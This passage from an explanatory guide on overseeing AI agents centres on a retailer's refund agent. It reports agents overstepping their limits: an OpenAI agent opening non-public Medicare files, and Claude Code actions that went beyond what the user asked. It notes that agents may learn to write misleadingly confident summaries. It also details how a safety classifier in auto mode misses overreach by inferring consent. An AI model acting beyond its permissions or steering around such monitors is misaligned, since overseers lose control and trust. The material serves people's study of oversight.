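The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to interrupt its own work, but not whether it acted early or late. Judging the timing would require comparing what happened with a threshold the company had set beforehand. A company that both decides on a pause and reports it can make this easier by publishing the threshold in advance.

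The other case concerns notification. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI took between one and three months to learn of the access, depending on the exact dates, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The EU's deadlines are only a comparison for an Australian incident, but even 10 days is more than three times the 72 hours that EU law allows for reporting a data breach. OpenAI would have met the AI Act's general 15-day deadline only if it had learned of the access in the last few days of August.

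A faster notification rule would have shortened only the second part, because such deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. The retailer therefore needs a limit on how long an event can go unnoticed. Each night, it could check every file its agents opened against their permissions, which would cut the detection delay to about a day if the access log is complete. The head of data would then have 24 hours to tell the owner of any file an agent shouldn't have opened, even if the cause is still unknown. The owner may need to warn people or close off access, and can't start until someone tells them.

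## Loosening, replacing or restoring human review

Every response on the ladder adds review or stops part of the system. The retailer also needs a way to review less, because a trigger that rarely finds an error takes up time that reviewers could spend on other cases.

Suppose 40 requests a day reach a reviewer only because they are the customer's third refund in 30 days, and the system is wrong on 3% of them. Reviewing them costs $160 a day. If reviewers catch 82% of the errors and reverse 2% of the correct decisions, they prevent about one error a day and add about 0.8, which cuts losses by only $17 a day. Dropping the trigger would save the retailer about $140 a day.

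### The evidence for dropping a trigger

The retailer doesn't know in advance that the error rate is 3%, and it can't infer this from a low override rate because reviewers may be missing errors. A senior reviewer should therefore decide 200 random cases from this trigger without seeing the earlier answers. With this team, a review pays for itself only if the chance of error is above 8.3%. The same binomial test as in the pilot gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 8.3% if the sample contains at most nine errors. A trigger with a 3% error rate would pass about 92% of the time. The check costs $800, which the retailer recovers in six days if it drops the trigger.

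As in the pilot, a sample of this size provides little evidence about rare, severe losses, so 200 harmless cases don't justify dropping the trigger for possible injuries. The retailer could reasonably relax a trigger for rare, severe losses if the possible loss became smaller, for instance if its bank began letting it recall transfers for 24 hours.

### Changes that void earlier tests

A test result applies to the system, people and cases tested. Some changes need only a small retest, but before any change goes live, someone has to decide how much retesting it needs.

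| Change | Why the old result may not hold | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| AI model, or the software that runs it | It may make new kinds of error, and its scores may shift | Past cases with known answers, then a new pilot |
| Tools or permissions | The same mistake can now do more damage | The gate and the stop drill, with a person approving every use of the new tool at first |
| Prompt or returns policy | Cases near the changed rule may get different answers | Cases on both sides of the rule, plus a random sample of the rest |
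| Customers | People in a new country may write differently or make other claims | A separate audit sample for the new group |
| Mix of cases | The average error rate can rise even if the system is no worse at any type of case | Recalculate the average, and sample types that used to be rare |
| Reviewers or their screen | The detection rate may fall | A new set of seeded errors |

A change in the mix of cases is the easiest to overlook because nobody has to approve it. If the system is wrong on 1% of charger refunds and 12% of phone refunds, and phones make up 10% of refunds, the overall error rate is 2.1%. If a recall raises the share of phones to 40%, the overall rate rises to 5.4%, above the retailer's 5% limit.

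Software changes can also come faster than an organisation can test them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) needed checking against version 2.1.246 of the coding agent in late August and again against version 2.1.322 eleven weeks later. The corrections included a change to the permission mode listed as the default for new sessions. The retailer should turn off automatic updates for its refund agent so that it can test each version before it goes live.

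Freezing everything isn't always possible, however. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, used one fixed version of Claude Code for its original runs, but a model released later didn't work with that version. The researchers tested the new model on a newer version, kept the other models on the original one and recorded the exception. Any difference between that model and the others could therefore come partly from the software, which is acceptable as long as the record shows the version difference.

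### A reversible procedure

The retailer should relax one trigger at a time. If it dropped the repeat-refund trigger and raised the confidence threshold in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in errors.

It can begin by dropping the trigger for half of its customers, chosen at random. Splitting by customer instead of by request means that someone who makes several claims always gets the same treatment. Each group will have about 20 affected requests a day. In the relaxed group, the system's decision takes effect at once and a senior reviewer checks it afterwards. In the comparison group, reviewers carry on as before and the senior reviewer checks their final decisions.

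After ten working days, the retailer has 200 audited cases from each group. If errors rose in both, the cause is probably something other than the relaxed review, such as a faulty new product. If customers in the relaxed group started making more repeat claims, they may have noticed that nobody checks their claims, which an audit of past cases couldn't have revealed.

If the relaxed group has nine errors or fewer and no new pattern of claims, the retailer can drop the trigger for everyone and continue to audit ten of these cases a day. The audit has to continue because the reviewers no longer see these cases. It costs $40 a day, which leaves about $100 of the daily saving.

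The retailer should write the condition for return before it relaxes anything. A sensible condition is that the trigger comes back if a batch of 200 audited cases contains ten or more errors, since the trigger would then fail the test that justified dropping it. If the true error rate stays at 3%, about one batch in 12 will restore the trigger unnecessarily. If the rate has climbed to 8.3%, a batch will restore it 97% of the time. At ten audited cases a day, a batch takes 20 working days, so a single severe loss should restore the trigger immediately. The software should make the change itself, because the manager who announced the saving may want to wait for one more batch. (An emergency pause is separate and doesn't depend on this audit.)

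Restoring this trigger also requires enough reviewers, because it adds four hours of reviews a day. If the retailer had meanwhile cut its team from four reviewers to three, about 11% of cases would again miss the 30-minute window for cancelling a refund. The fourth reviewer can do other work, but should stay available until the relaxed rule has lasted through a busy season.

### How Claude Code replaced its prompts

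Claude Code used to prompt users for approval before each file change and command by default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Users approved 97% of these prompts. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a separate AI model, called a *classifier*, sorts actions into those to allow and those to block (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

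Many actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
- The classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests, outside services and changes elsewhere on the computer.

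Auto mode suspends any advance approval that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast check that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows go ahead. If it blocks an action, the same model reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Only a minority of actions need this slower and more expensive second stage.

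Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | Overreaching actions missed (52 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast check had stopped. Given 10,000 ordinary actions and ten overreaching ones, the two stages together would block about 40 ordinary actions and miss about two overreaching ones. The fast check alone would miss fewer than one overreaching action but block 850 ordinary ones.

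The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. All 52 were real actions in which the agent went beyond what an Anthropic employee had asked for, and they were included because the employee refused them or someone flagged them later. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do worse on it.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake by cancelling an order when a customer wrote "please sort out my order".

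The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and withholds tool results because they may contain hostile text. Without this information, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job it proposes to cancel.

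### The return to manual approval

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the run ends.

Wrong blocks would rarely trigger the rule if they were unrelated. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, 20 of them would take about 5,000 ordinary actions, and three in a row would almost never happen. But wrong blocks may be related. Help Net Security mentions that the classifier can block routine work because nobody has configured which of the company's own systems it should trust. It would then block the same kind of action repeatedly.

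Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the April documentation, adds that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action under review. The return to manual approval may therefore last for only one decision, whereas the retailer's restored trigger stays in place until someone finds the cause and repeats the test.

This rule also can't detect a classifier that has become too lenient, because it counts only blocked actions, not those wrongly allowed. If an update made the classifier miss half of all overreaching actions, manual approval would return less often. An organisation that relies on such a check also needs to audit allowed actions.

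### The August results

In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous test commands, or 89%. Paid testers had stopped 13.6% of the same commands. The classifier's higher rate isn't evidence that it had improved since March, when it caught 83%, because the test commands were clearly dangerous, while judging the March actions often depended on what the user had agreed to.

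The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so it seems the two tended to miss the same commands. A specialist who had time to study each command might catch more of those the classifier misses.

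Anthropic also had an outside company, Apollo Research, look for weaknesses in the classifier. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested it on cases Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Retesting only the cases the old version had missed would have shown the improvement but not the new misses.

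Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Large companies and customers who paid for direct access to the models still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, but scripted runs and the configuration for US health-privacy law still started with manual approval.

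### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Test commands can't show what happens in ordinary work, so Anthropic also compared real manual and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

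People chose their own mode, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode prevents harm. Those who chose manual approval may have been working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious, and the comparison would then overstate the benefit of auto mode. Or they may have been more careful, in which case it understates the benefit. Nobody can tell which without knowing more about their work.

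The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm was across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be 72. Auto mode would have a slightly higher overall rate of harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. These counts are invented, and the real ones could show the opposite. Anthropic didn't publish them, so readers can't compare the overall rates or calculate a confidence interval.

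The grading could also favour auto mode. The classifier's main weakness in March was inferring consent that the user had not given. If the grading model has the same weakness, it will record some of the classifier's misses as actions the user requested, and the 2.4% will not include them. People could check this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

As with the study of paid testers, Anthropic reported these results itself, in the post that announced the new default. It could have gathered much better evidence by switching a random half of accounts to the new default in August, leaving the others on manual approval for a month and comparing harm across all sessions. The existing comparison makes it less likely that auto mode causes a large increase in harm, but it is weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm.

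In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it announced the new default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

Users now have to remember this advice and change the setting, whereas the old default asked them automatically. A company can avoid relying on their memory because Anthropic lets users and administrators write rules that always block an action or always require a person's approval, and the software applies these rules before the classifier. Similarly, the retailer could use an automated check for small refunds and still require a person to approve every large bank transfer.

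### Can an agent earn autonomy?

AI developers, researchers and government officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 argued for *earned autonomy*, in which an organisation can relax approval requirements for an agent that has performed reliably. This bases the requirements on measured results instead of a fixed level of autonomy. Agents now take too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and people who have to try stop paying attention. It is better to ask for a human decision at selected points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

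The retailer's procedure follows this reasoning. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that while the agent improves, people who mostly watch it get less practice at the work and gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. They also lose track of what the agent is doing. When a rare failure comes, they are less able to deal with it than they were at the start. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

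Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent trained on careless approvals may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make it even harder for reviewers to notice a problem.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because someone has to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a search engine only returns pages to read. They say better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the skill and attention to assess it, and no screen design fixes a shift that is too long. They also reject the claim that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has demonstrated such systems, and training on people's preferences can't correct the problem if those people prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

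Supporters of earned autonomy can answer that asking people to approve more actions wouldn't preserve their judgement either. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and they also want clear limits within which an agent can act alone, so that people can focus on the decisions that need their attention. The main disagreement is about what counts as a good record. If an agent earns autonomy through approvals, inattentive reviewers can give it a perfect record. A record based on blind audits and seeded errors avoids this, although it doesn't stop reviewers from losing their skills afterwards.

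It is much less certain how quickly people lose those skills. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws together other people's research, some of which consists of users' own reports or studies of other activities, such as writing essays with AI. It doesn't test whether its remedies work for people who supervise agents. The concern is still serious for the retailer, because its plan to restore a trigger assumes that reviewers have kept the skills to do the work.

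Reviewers can also lose influence over a decision without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with an AI agent, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies as Claude Code. The analysts made four analytical choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

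Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, since both options were reasonable. The trial didn't test whether a persuasive colleague would have had the same effect, and the agent's lean on the final recommendation itself had no statistically significant effect. But the trial, whose researchers work with Anthropic, raises a problem for accountability. An organisation may hold an analyst responsible for a choice that a coin flip largely settled, and the analyst's written reasons won't reveal this.

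This is a reason for the retailer to name who is responsible for deciding to relax a trigger. No reviewer sees the refunds that go out as a result, so the trigger's owner should answer for them. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep anyone who benefits from approving an agent's work from overseeing that agent. The manager whose budget gains from fewer reviews therefore shouldn't judge the audit.

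Their other remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and asking reviewers for their own view before they see the agent's. The retailer could easily combine the last two by having each of its four reviewers decide five escalated cases a day before the screen shows the system's proposal. A senior reviewer could then sample from the 400 unaided decisions made over 20 working days. If the reviewers' accuracy is falling, the retailer should stop relaxing triggers until they have had more practice, because it may need them to take the work back.
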